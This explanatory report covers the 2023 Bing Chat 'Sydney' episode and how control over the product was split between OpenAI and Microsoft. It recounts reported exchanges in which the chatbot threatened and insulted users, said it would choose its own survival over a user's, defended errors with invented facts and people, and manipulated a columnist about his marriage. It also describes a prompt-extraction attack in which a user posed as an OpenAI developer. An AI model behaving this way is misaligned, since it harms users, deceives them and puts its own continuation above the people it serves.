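# Bing Chat's "Sydney" Episode of 2023 and the Division of Control between OpenAI and Microsoft

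## What was Bing Chat, and which company made which part?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. A language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, generated the replies. Microsoft supplied the search results, the standing instructions, the filters and the web page. It opened the service as a limited preview with a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, threatened them or declared its love. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the feature, and the public adopted the name for its erratic persona. By mid-March, Fortune (2023) was explaining how chatbots "go off the rails", citing a bot that insists on false information and one that tries to seduce users into leaving their spouses. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept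 the service open. It renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023, according to a Microsoft support page.

OpenAI was the model developer, meaning it trained the underlying model. Microsoft was the integrator, meaning it built OpenAI's model into its own product and offered that product to users. What each company could have done about Sydney depends on which parts of the chatbot it controlled. It is fairly clear which company controlled most of the parts, but not which one controlled the tuning of the model.

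### From base model to chatbot

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer first pretrains it on billions of sentences, many of them from the internet, to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), posted nine days after the Bing launch, gives the example of filling in the word after "instead of turning left, she turned". In the process, the model picks up grammar, many facts, some ability to reason and some of the biases in the text.

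The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, five more questions or an angry forum reply, because all of these follow questions on the internet.

The developer turns the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of selected examples. OpenAI wrote that its human reviewers rate possible outputs under guidelines it gives them, and that the model generalises from those ratings to requests nobody anticipated. It said the process was more like training a dog than ordinary programming.

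Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the kind of fine-tuning most often mentioned in arguments about Sydney. The developer has the model write several answers to one request, and people rank them. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It then adjusts the language model in many small steps towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

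OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* described RLHF as the main technique for aligning the language models the company had deployed. It reported that people preferred the RLHF-trained InstructGPT models to a pretrained model 100 times larger. The fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. Two chatbots can therefore share the same pretraining and still behave very differently.

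Pretraining and fine-tuning both change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user, and it does not change the weights. Microsoft called its version the metaprompt. *The new Bing*, Microsoft's April 2023 description of its safety work, gives as an example an instruction to use whichever language the user chooses. The model treats such an instruction as more text to continue from, and how reliably it follows the instruction depends a good deal on its tuning.

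Grounding also works through the text the model receives, because Microsoft feeds it search results to draw on in its answer. The company conceded that the model could still add information that was not in the sources, and that in early evaluations this seemed more common with calculations, financial figures, exact dates and prices.

Bing's filters were separate from the language model. They used classifiers, machine-learning models that sort text into categories, to flag harmful material in a user's message or in the finished reply. When they flagged something, the system could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user back to ordinary search.

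### The partnership in early 2023

Microsoft had been financing OpenAI since 2019. Quartz (2026), covering the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies, gave the amounts as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. When the companies announced the last of these deals on 23 January 2023, they spoke only of a "multibillion dollar investment". The public learned of the $10 billion figure through the press, including *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023), which described the sum as reported.

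Microsoft (2023) said it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products, and that each company could sell the resulting technology independently. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that it trained all its models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which would remain its only cloud provider. Neither company mentioned Bing in its announcement, though Bing Chat launched fifteen days later.

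Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a fuller account of the terms in court three years later. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports his testimony that Microsoft held an "exclusive" licence to use OpenAI's technology and make it commercially available, while OpenAI kept the right to sell it too. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Piedmont Exedra did not report which of the three deals brought which right, so it is slightly uncertain whether all these terms applied when Bing Chat launched.

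Nadella testified that the agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but no control over the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft Role* (2026). He had reason to deny control, since Musk was accusing Microsoft of aiding a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. Fortune's reporters, who had seen documents from the deal in January 2023, described nearly the opposite arrangement. As Bove relayed, they wrote that OpenAI was in essence "lending the company to Microsoft" until Microsoft had earned its investment back.

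The licence mattered more for Bing than the ownership because it let Microsoft build a product on a model it had not made. GeekWire, which followed the testimony by audio, quoted Nadella saying Microsoft was "outsourcing" much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". OpenAI does not hold a veto over a Microsoft product in any of these accounts, although the companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release.

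### One question through Prometheus

Prometheus was Microsoft's name for the system that connected OpenAI's model to Bing's search index. In *Building the New Bing*, published in February 2023, Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president responsible for search, called it an AI model, which is misleading. Microsoft's launch announcement had called it a "collection of capabilities and techniques", which better fits Ribas's own diagram, where a third component draws on OpenAI's model and the Bing index.

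That component is the Bing Orchestrator, and a user's question goes to it first. It uses Bing and the GPT model together to write internal search queries in successive rounds, taking the conversation so far into account. Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explains how Bing AI Chat uses ChatGPT and Search with Prometheus* gives a real example, in which its author asked the chatbot "why does bing call their ai chat technology prometheus and what does it do?" and the Orchestrator turned the question into the query "bing ai chat technology prometheus".

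Bing then runs the internal queries against its index and ranks the resulting pages. The OpenAI model receives text from the top results, along with the user's message, the recent conversation history and the metaprompt. The model then writes its reply, and because Prometheus has supplied the pages, it can include clickable citations in its sentences.

Any pretrained model's training data stop at some date, and the search step lets the chatbot use newer information. A Search Engine Land writer published an article at 5:08 one afternoon, and by about 6:30 the chatbot was using it to answer someone else's question.

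Microsoft's classifiers can stop the reply before it appears. Prometheus finishes by attaching ordinary Bing answers where they are relevant, such as a weather forecast, share price or sports score. If the user writes back, the process repeats with the last exchange added to the model's input. Ribas admitted that very long chats could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to a tone Microsoft had not intended, which was why it had capped their length.

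Nearly all of this account comes from Microsoft, which was promoting the product. Search Engine Land's example independently confirms that Bing Chat rewrote queries, but nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could see what passed between the Orchestrator and the model.

### Who held each layer

| Layer | What it determines | Who held it | How clear the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's general abilities | OpenAI, on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers | Clear; OpenAI has confirmed it |
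| Tuning (fine-tuning, RLHF) | The model's default manner and how well it follows instructions | OpenAI for its own products; for the Bing model, uncertain | Unclear |
| System prompt | Standing instructions for every chat | Microsoft | Clear |
| Search data | What current information the model receives | Microsoft | Clear |
| Filters | Which messages and replies the system stops | Microsoft, with some help from OpenAI on safeguards | Mostly clear; OpenAI's share is unknown |
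| Interface | Sign-in, waiting list, length of chats, switch between search and chat | Microsoft | Clear |
| Release decision | When the public gets access | Microsoft for Bing; OpenAI for GPT-4 under its own name | Clear who launched; the part that the joint board played is in dispute |

In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in late 2023, Microsoft used Bing Chat as its example of a product for which it "designs and develops the end-to-end system". The paper also describes a safety review of the finished product that Microsoft runs on its own, after the joint review of the model.

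The uncertainty about tuning comes largely from Microsoft's use of the word "customized". At the launch, Microsoft announced that the OpenAI model was "customized specifically for search", without saying who had customised it. Five weeks later its wording was "which we've customized for search", as quoted in Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023). "We" suggests that Microsoft did the work, but customising a model can mean either training it further or leaving its weights unchanged and writing a metaprompt and a search system around it.

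Microsoft's April document favours the second reading, because "customized" there refers to a set of techniques for joining the model to web search, namely Prometheus. Ribas's post points slightly the other way. He wrote of improving "the grounding and tone of the model", and companies usually set tone by fine-tuning, though a prompt can shift it too. It would not have been unusual for Microsoft to do the fine-tuning itself, since OpenAI explains in a later guide to its technology that customers can fine-tune its models for their own tasks.

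Microsoft's testers also had some influence on the model, even if they never trained it. They tested it jointly with OpenAI's staff, deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, and Microsoft wrote in April that what the two teams learned "contributed to advances in model development". OpenAI's public explanations of RLHF from this period cover ChatGPT and InstructGPT but not the Bing model, and how much RLHF that model had been through by 7 February became the main dispute about the cause of its behaviour.

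### From first access to public release

The dates before November 2022 come from Microsoft's executives and researchers, who gave them months afterwards and only to the nearest season.

- Early summer 2022: a small group of senior leaders and responsible-AI specialists at Microsoft begins using OpenAI technology "similar to what the world now knows as ChatGPT", as the company's president, Brad Smith, recalled in Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023).
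- Summer 2022: OpenAI shares its next-generation GPT model with Microsoft, by Ribas's account. Microsoft's internal ethics committee, Aether, makes a rapid evaluation of an early GPT-4, which the researcher Hanna Wallach described in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers with Hanna Wallach* as a starting point and not a full assessment.
- Late summer 2022: joint testing with OpenAI begins, on the model without added safeguards.
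- A couple of months after the Aether evaluation: Wallach learns that Microsoft is building GPT-4, "or the latest version of GPT-4", into Bing.
- End of November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on the older GPT-3.5. It reaches an estimated 100 million users in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).
- 23 January 2023: the two companies announce the third phase of their partnership.
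- 7 February 2023: Microsoft launches the new Bing in limited preview. It describes the model as more powerful than ChatGPT and does not call it GPT-4.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. The same day Microsoft confirms that Bing has been running "an early version" of it for five weeks, something that, as GeekWire's *Microsoft confirms Bing's AI-powered search chatbot is running on OpenAI's new GPT-4* noted, people had largely assumed.

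Early GPT-4 went through several versions. Aether evaluated one of them in the summer, and Wallach's remark suggests that a newer one went into Bing in the autumn. In its March confirmation, Microsoft did not identify which version people had used on 7 February, or explain how it differed from the one OpenAI had just released.

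## What did the chatbot say to its users?

People on the waiting list began getting access in the week after the launch, and press coverage drew mostly on conversations from 12 to 16 February 2023.

### The year and the film, 12 February

A Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where *Avatar* was showing that day, meaning the sequel released in December 2022. The chatbot correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023 but said the film was not out because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot changed the date to 12 February 2022 and advised waiting about ten months.

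The programmer Simon Willison quoted much of the exchange on his blog (Willison (2023), in *Bing*). The user sent at least a dozen messages, none of them abusive. When the user's phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus or the wrong settings. It called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and wrote "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." It ended by asking the user to apologise, drop the argument or start again "with a better attitude". Below this, Bing displayed reply buttons, one of which contained a ready-made apology.

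Dazed magazine reported a similar quarrel, in which the chatbot disputed a technology journalist's account of his own high school's history and told him he was making himself look "foolish and stubborn".

### Marvin von Hagen, 14 February

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, posed as an OpenAI developer and asked the chatbot to print its "full Sydney document". It produced a list of instructions, which he posted on Twitter. Others obtained nearly the same text by different methods. According to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, Microsoft confirmed to The Verge, a technology news site, that the instructions were genuine.

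Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew about him, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. His post of the reply, which My Modern Met reproduced, is dated 14 February. In the version Willison quotes, Bing first searched the web for his name. The reply listed his university, a student project he had co-founded and his Twitter follower count, and mentioned that he had tweeted about its rules. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. It said it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", warned that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again, and ended with a smiley.

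Von Hagen's message had asked the chatbot to choose between protecting its rules from him and not harming him, so the ranking answered his question, but he had not asked for the warning about the authorities. The reply was probably the first in the chat, because it began with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked instructions reserved for the start of a conversation.

Other reports quote the chatbot differently. In The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, it calls von Hagen a threat to its "security and privacy", while TIME quotes a milder reply about respecting boundaries. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and von Hagen presumably asked more than once.

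The Oxford researcher Toby Ord shared another, more openly confrontational exchange. According to BigDATAwire's *Has Microsoft's New Bing 'Chat Mode' Already Gone Off the Rails?* (2023), von Hagen asked the chatbot whether it knew he might be able to shut it down, then told it that it was bluffing. It replied that it could report his IP address, block his access to Bing, publish his personal information and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree. Tangermann's *Microsoft's Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It* reports another of von Hagen's screenshots, in which the chatbot compared his survival with its own and wrote "I would probably choose my own".

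### Kevin Roose's two hours, 14 February

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours on the evening of February 14, 2023. The newspaper published the whole transcript with his column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), removing only some annotations that contained links. The transcript includes 61 messages from Roose, so readers can see what came before each change in the chatbot's replies.

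The first fourteen messages were mild. Roose asked for the chatbot's code name and its rules, which it would not show him. When he asked whether it wished to change any of the rules, it said no. When he asked it to imagine one new ability, it chose seeing images and said it would like to look at the Northern Lights.

In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot summarised Jung from search results and wrote that it was "just a chat mode", but then suggested that it might have a shadow self after all. Roose asked it to "tap into that feeling" and to be as unfiltered as possible. It began by writing that its answer was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", then gave a long list of wishes to be free of its rules and of the Bing team, including "I want to be alive." After Roose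 praised its honesty and asked it to stay in its shadow self, it wrote that it would most like to be human.

Roose then asked what destructive acts would satisfy this shadow self. The chatbot began a list, but the text disappeared and was replaced by a stock message saying it did not know how to discuss the topic. Roose asked again as a pure hypothetical, and this time the answer stayed up. It included deleting the data on Bing's servers, spreading malware and manipulating users into illegal acts. When he asked for something more extreme, the chatbot wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and that answer vanished too. The chatbot asked to change the subject. When Roose pressed on "as a friend", it called him "pushy and manipulative" and asked him to leave it alone. He apologised, and the two agreed to be friends.

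Roose then asked about the people who had built it, and the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, telling an anecdote about each. Alice, Bob and Carol are stock placeholder names in computing. When Roose could not find them on the companies' websites, the chatbot said they used false names with it for security. He called this unfair and suggested that its makers feared it would betray them. A third answer, on how it would hack into systems, disappeared before it was finished. In his 42nd message, Roose wrote that he trusted and liked the chatbot. It replied that he was one of its favourite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret.

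Roose said yes. After some stalling, the chatbot wrote in its 44th reply that it was not Bing but Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex" (Codex was OpenAI's model for writing computer code), and that it was in love with him. Fifteen of the seventeen replies that followed returned to love or to being with him. When Roose said he was married, the chatbot replied that he did not love his spouse. He answered that they had just had a lovely Valentine's dinner, and it called the dinner boring. He tried to change the subject five times, to topics including the chatbot's new role in Bing, films and programming languages. Only a request for help in buying a rake produced an ordinary search answer, with advice on handles and materials. Two messages later the chatbot wrote that it wanted "to love you and be loved by you".

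### The Associated Press and Seth Lazar, 15 and 16 February

Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, asked the chatbot about its factual mistakes. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, he writes that it complained about earlier news coverage, denied the errors and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence linking him to a 1990s murder, and called him short, with an ugly face and bad teeth. He dates one such dialogue to Wednesday 15 February.

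O'Brien calls the conversation "long-running" but does not give the number of messages. He says the chatbot turned defensive "after just a handful of questions" about its past errors. The radio report *How Microsoft's experiment in artificial intelligence tech backfired* (Allyn, 2023) adds that the insults began only after O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should pull the plug. On the Thursday, AP asked the chatbot for comment. It wrote that it did not recall comparing anyone to Hitler and that it was unfair to call it insulting.

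Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording that same week in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", among other threats, before the message disappeared. On 16 February he posted another exchange and wrote that the chatbot had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to Roose (Lazar, 2023, *Tweet*). He did not describe in his posts what led to the threats in either chat.

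Lazar, Roose and O'Brien all saw text appear and then vanish. In O'Brien's case, a fact about the cereal mascot Cap'n Crunch replaced a toxic answer within seconds. Microsoft's filters were therefore catching some of the worst output, but only after the user had begun to read it.

### Four kinds of output, and who asked for them

These conversations contain four kinds of troubling text, each a different failure. Users had invited some much more than others.

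| Kind of output | Where the user had invited it | Where it came unasked |
|---|---|---|
| False claims defended with hostility | In none of these cases, though the users did argue back | The quarrel over the year; the denials to O'Brien |
| Threats | Von Hagen's contest over who could harm whom | The warning that it would report von Hagen; the threat to expose O'Brien |
| Claims of feeling or of wanting freedom | Roose's "shadow self" | The statement that it was only pretending to be Bing |
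| Attempts to influence the user | Partly, where Roose asked why it loved him | The insistence that his marriage was unhappy; the ready-made apology |

The arguments over facts are the best evidence that hostility could arise in ordinary use, since someone looking for cinema times was not testing the chatbot's limits, at least at the start. Plain errors were common. Willison relates that a writer called Dmitri Brereton found invented figures in a summary of company accounts from Microsoft's launch demonstration. In the arguments, the chatbot defended an error by inventing something else. It insisted on the wrong year to support its claim about the film, and it said that employees who could not be found had false names. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #1*, a roundup of that week's examples, describes a user called Adam whom the chatbot claimed to remember. It supplied summaries of their chats at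 Halloween and Christmas, before he could have used it.

When the chatbot claimed to have feelings, it was usually answering a question about them. One Reddit user told the chatbot that it could not remember earlier conversations and asked how that made it feel. It answered "sad and scared", and later asked "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked for an AI that was the opposite of Sydney, and the chatbot produced a vengeful persona called Venom. Mowshowitz argues that the "shadow self" passage was a very good answer to Roose's question, and that nobody should take a text predictor's account of its feelings too seriously when the user has asked for one. The transcript supports this, since the chatbot at first said it was only a chat mode and then labelled its answer an experiment.

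His argument works less well for the last third of the conversation. Roose had offered friendship and trust and had asked for something the chatbot had never told anyone, so an intimate confession was a natural continuation. He also prolonged the subject for a while by asking why it loved him and whether it declared its love to many people. But the chatbot offered the secret and brought up love itself, and it went on after he had called the talk uncomfortable and asked to change the topic. Roose partly invited the declaration, but he did not invite the chatbot to keep returning to it for much of the next hour or to tell him that his marriage was unhappy. He admits that he could have closed the window, but he stayed to see whether the chatbot would return to its search manner.

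### What the transcripts can bear

A transcript shows that the chatbot could produce a certain text, but not how often it did. People post conversations because they are strange, and the collections that circulated that month deliberately gathered failures. Some users had worked to elicit them. Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the process to a video game in which the player must learn to "unlock" Sydney, sometimes starting over because a search result tended to bring back the ordinary Bing.

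A smaller concern is whether the screenshots are authentic. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compiled one of the best-known lists of examples, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023). He could not be certain that every example was real, but he was fairly confident because he included only cases with screenshots and they shared habits, such as heavy repetition, that he thought a human would find hard to fake. Willison trusted the *Avatar* screenshots partly because they resembled other examples. Resemblance is weak evidence once examples are public, because anyone can copy the style. The Roose transcript, Lazar's recording and O'Brien's first-hand account are stronger evidence.

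The chatbot had no means of carrying out its threats. It could search the web and write text, and Roose told his readers that it could talk about hacking or spreading propaganda but not do either. Von Hagen told TIME that he did not feel at risk for the moment, because the tool's abilities were limited. The chatbot's stories about its own past were no more credible than its threats. In a chat on 15 February with Nathan Edwards, an editor at The Verge, it claimed to have spied on a Microsoft developer, fallen in love with him and murdered him. Since it made up this murder, as well as three colleagues with anecdotes, its statements about its own wishes are not reliable either.

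Text alone can do harm, however. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that the chatbot sometimes defamed people, could leave users deeply disturbed and could suggest that they harm others. He thought it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to treat this as a matter of tone. Lazar saw the danger in mass manipulation rather than a runaway machine. The transcripts document attempts at manipulation, but no account from that month shows a user acting on the chatbot's urging.

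### Microsoft's figures

Only Microsoft could count the ordinary chats, and on the evening of 15 February, a day before Roose's column appeared, it published a blog post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge* (Microsoft). Microsoft reported that it had testers in more than 169 countries and that 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It said the problems arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions", and that most users would not see replies in an unintended style because they took a lot of prompting to produce. It also mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions".

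The 71% figure is not much use for judging Sydney. Microsoft did not publish the number of ratings behind it, and the figure seems to cover Bing's answers to searches, since Microsoft discusses chat separately in the post. The threshold of fifteen questions fits Roose's conversation, where the "shadow self" passage came in the sixteenth reply, but not O'Brien's handful of questions, or von Hagen's chat if the warning came in the first reply. Even the *Avatar* quarrel may have had fewer than fifteen questions.

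Later in February Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that the bad cases were "a handful of examples out of many, many thousands", and that the preview had reached a million testers. He was comparing the examples people had published with everything people had typed, so his "handful" left out hostile replies that users never published. Hubinger's list alone had reached eleven examples. The true rate may still have been very low, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the vast majority of chats were shorter and more focused than Roose's. Microsoft published no rate of hostile replies that could confirm how common they were.

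### How the incident database recorded it

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, has several entries on the episode. One covers factual errors from 7 February, classed as misinformation, and another covers the film quarrel of 12 February. *Incident 477*, on invented facts and imitated emotions in long conversations, and *Incident 503*, on threats against users, are both dated 14 February.

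The last two entries cover the same product in the same week but assign the roles differently. For the long conversations, the database lists OpenAI as the developer and Microsoft as the party harmed, and leaves the deployer blank. For the threats, it lists both companies as developers and Microsoft as the deployer. It counts both companies among the harmed, along with von Hagen, Lazar and Bing Chat's users.

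## What did Microsoft control, before and after the launch?

Microsoft could change what Bing Chat did without anyone retraining the OpenAI model, through the system prompt, the search data, the filters and the terms of access. It had used nearly all of these controls by the launch on 7 February, except for a limit on chat length, which it added ten days later.

### The system prompt

Within days of the launch, users got the chatbot to disclose its system prompt. On 14 February, The Verge printed all 38 rules in Warren's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*. Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that the rules were genuine and were part of "an evolving list of controls" that the company was still adjusting. She said that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat experience and was being phased out. The name still appeared in nearly every rule,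 including the one that forbade the chatbot to reveal it.

The identity rules required the chatbot to call itself "Bing Search", and to say "this is Bing" only at the start of a conversation. Its replies had to be informative and logical, but also "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", and could not be vague, controversial or off-topic. The chatbot had to search the web whenever that might help, up to three times per turn. It had to give references for factual statements and add no information of its own when the results were insufficient. After each reply it had to suggest short messages the user could send next, which presumably explains the ready-made apology that appeared under the argument about *Avatar*.

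Microsoft's prompt limited the chatbot to one reply per turn and left it free to add detail, but set no maximum length for a reply or a conversation.

Most of the refusals concerned content. The chatbot had to decline to write jokes that could hurt a group of people, and it could not violate copyright on books or song lyrics. It also had to refuse to reveal or change its rules, which the prompt described as "confidential and permanent". The longest rule dealt with harmful requests, including those made under a pretext such as testing or acting. If the answer would do no harm, the chatbot could comply with a short disclaimer. Otherwise it had to offer a harmless summary of search results or perform a similar, harmless task. None of the 38 rules mentions feelings, arguments with the user or claims to be conscious.

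The chatbot broke many of these rules that week. It told Reddit users that it was Sydney. It invented three colleagues for Roose, although the rules on search should have limited it to what it had found. It compared a reporter to Hitler, which seems to conflict with its instruction to be positive and avoid controversy. The threat to von Hagen may have come partly from the prompt, because Microsoft had told the model that the rules were confidential and permanent and had not told it to put a user's safety above them.

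*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), a post on the AI Incident Database's blog, compares the rules with the transcript of Roose's conversation. The chatbot followed some of them. When Roose asked to see the rules, it refused, using the prompt's wording. It followed the rule about its code name only briefly. It declined to disclose the name, but when Roose asked whether it was Sydney, it asked how he knew.

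Even when the chatbot refused to show its rules, it revealed some of their wording. When Roose asked how it felt about them, it answered that they helped it to be positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging, which is almost word for word the prompt's rule on tone. When he asked for an example of a harmful request, it described someone asking for a joke that could hurt a group of people. The prompt contains the same phrase, so the chatbot had probably made up the incident from the rule. These matches are also good evidence that Roose's chat used a prompt very close to the published one.

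The rule on pretexts may have contributed to the "shadow self" responses. Roose in effect asked the chatbot to play a role, and it did so with a disclaimer, as the rule allowed for harmless requests. The chatbot omitted the disclaimer from its next reply, though the rule required one every time.

McGregor argues that such instructions do not bind a chatbot the way people expect. He compares it to an improvising actor who accepts whatever a partner introduces. The model weighs its instructions against everything the user has written since. To test this, he asked ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. When he typed the opening of the musical tag "Shave and a haircut", it completed the line with the phrase and apologised. One exchange with a different chatbot proves little about Bing, but it shows the kind of failure he means. He goes too far when he adds that the hidden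 rules, the earlier messages and ordinary internet speech can explain every reply to Roose, since an explanation that broad would fit almost any transcript.

The prompt's great advantage was that Microsoft could rewrite it quickly and at any time. Warren noticed that by 14 February the request that had first exposed the rules no longer worked, apparently because Microsoft had blocked it. But the model might not follow a rewritten rule.

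### What Microsoft tested before the launch

Microsoft's document on responsible AI, issued in April 2023, two months after the trouble began, gives the fullest account of the safety work. The work started with red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails. Microsoft and OpenAI first tested the model on its own. Before the preview opened, a team of Microsoft specialists then ran "numerous rounds" of tests on the finished Bing features, looking for ways an attacker could exploit the product. Other testers used the features without hostile intent and looked for shortcomings.

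Red-teaming produces examples of failure but no rate, so Microsoft also built a system to measure how well Bing avoided harmful replies:

1. Its specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular kind of harm.
2. A second chatbot followed the templates, playing the user, and talked to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations, under guidelines that Microsoft had adapted from those that expert linguists use.
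4. Staff revised the guidelines until the model's labels largely agreed with human ones.
5. Microsoft calculated a score from the labels.

Microsoft also measured jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions, and statements that the search results did not support. It updated the measurements whenever the product changed.

Microsoft published none of the scores in this document. It also left out the number of simulated conversations and their length in turns, and the length would be the most useful figure here. It called the method "updated", so it is unclear how much of it existed on 7 February.

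The filters targeted similar dangers. Microsoft's examples are self-harm and violence, graphic content, intellectual property, inaccurate information, hateful speech and illegal activities. In Roose's conversation, the filters removed the chatbot's messages about destructive acts and hacking but left its declarations of love.

The last safeguard was the staged preview. Users needed a Microsoft account and a place from the waiting list, and holders of child accounts could not sign up. Microsoft wrote that starting with a small number of users would let it find and respond to misuse before a broader release. According to SupplyChainBrain, a trade site that ran a short version of the New York Times's reporting, only a few thousand people had access at first, and the company planned to admit millions by the end of February. Mehdi was already speaking of a million testers that month. Growth that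 fast would leave Microsoft little time to learn from one group of users before admitting the next.

### Why long personal conversations fell outside the tests

Most of this work involved searching for forbidden content or for people trying to obtain it. Much of Sydney's behaviour involved neither. For example, a declaration of love is not hate speech, and a user could end up arguing with the chatbot about what year it was without having attacked it.

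The simulations were also limited because somebody had to think of a type of conversation before writing a template for it, and Microsoft had expected people to use the chat as a search engine. Its April document lists the intended uses as summaries of search results, follow-up questions and creative writing, and its sample prompt is about an anniversary trip within three hours' flight of London. In the first-week post, Microsoft wrote that people were also using the chat for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". Mehdi told the radio network NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal, in a report carried by WHYY as *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023).

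There is some evidence that this was foreseeable. SupplyChainBrain's account describes the problem as "well known in the small world of researchers who specialize in artificial intelligence". Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Microsoft had tried out a version of the chatbot in India, and that complaints from November 2022 about similar behaviour were still online. Microsoft had received these complaints, though the people who planned the February tests may never have seen them.

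Microsoft continued to defend its early release of the chatbot. In its first-week post, it wrote that the product could not improve "solely in the lab". About two weeks into the preview, Ribas wrote for Microsoft that the company had learned more from real users in that time "than in several months in the lab". Mehdi told NPR that Microsoft did not regret the release. In May, when announcing new features, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing "critical to our success".

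The argument has some force, because a million people will try things that no test team would think of. Narayanan conceded to NPR that a company that tried to anticipate every type of interaction might lose to its competitors, but he still thought Microsoft had not released the product responsibly at such a scale. Ribas's remark also reflects badly on the months in the lab. Roose needed one evening and no technical skill, so a few testers told to argue with the chatbot, or to talk to it about itself for two hours, would probably have found both problems before the launch.

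### The first explanation, 15 February

Microsoft gave two causes for the problems in its first-week post. In very long sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and Microsoft thought it might add a tool for clearing the conversation. The model also copied the user's tone at times, so Microsoft was looking at ways to give users more control. It also planned to send the model more search data and was considering a setting that let users choose between precise and creative answers.

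The diagnosis is open to dispute, but Microsoft based its repairs on it. Microsoft did not mention OpenAI in the post, and every remedy it proposed there was in a part of the product that it ran itself. It could also act quickly, since it was already releasing small fixes daily and larger ones weekly.

The post did not include a limit on the length of chats. Two days later, Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Microsoft was considering one to end conversations before the chatbot became confused and began responding to the user's tone. Microsoft introduced the limit the same day.

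### The caps and their easing

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five chat turns per session and 50 per day. It announced the limits in a second post under the main title *The new Bing & Edge*, and they took effect at once. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted users to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the earlier messages from the model's input. The limits needed no change to the model, and Microsoft imposed them ten days after the launch and a day after Roose's column appeared.

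Microsoft justified the five-turn cap with usage data. It wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But if a million testers had each held just one conversation, that 1% would still amount to 10,000 long ones. The cap also cut short conversations that ran past five turns but had fewer than 50 messages, and Microsoft did not publish how many of those there were. Two days earlier, it had said the trouble started at 15 questions, three times the new limit.

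The cap on chat length would have made Roose start a new chat twice before he reached the "shadow self", but it could not have prevented a threat in the chatbot's first reply, as the one von Hagen received probably was. Popular Science expected the cap to also make it harder for users to lead the chatbot past its restrictions step by step. Microsoft did not publish counts of hostile replies before and after the change.

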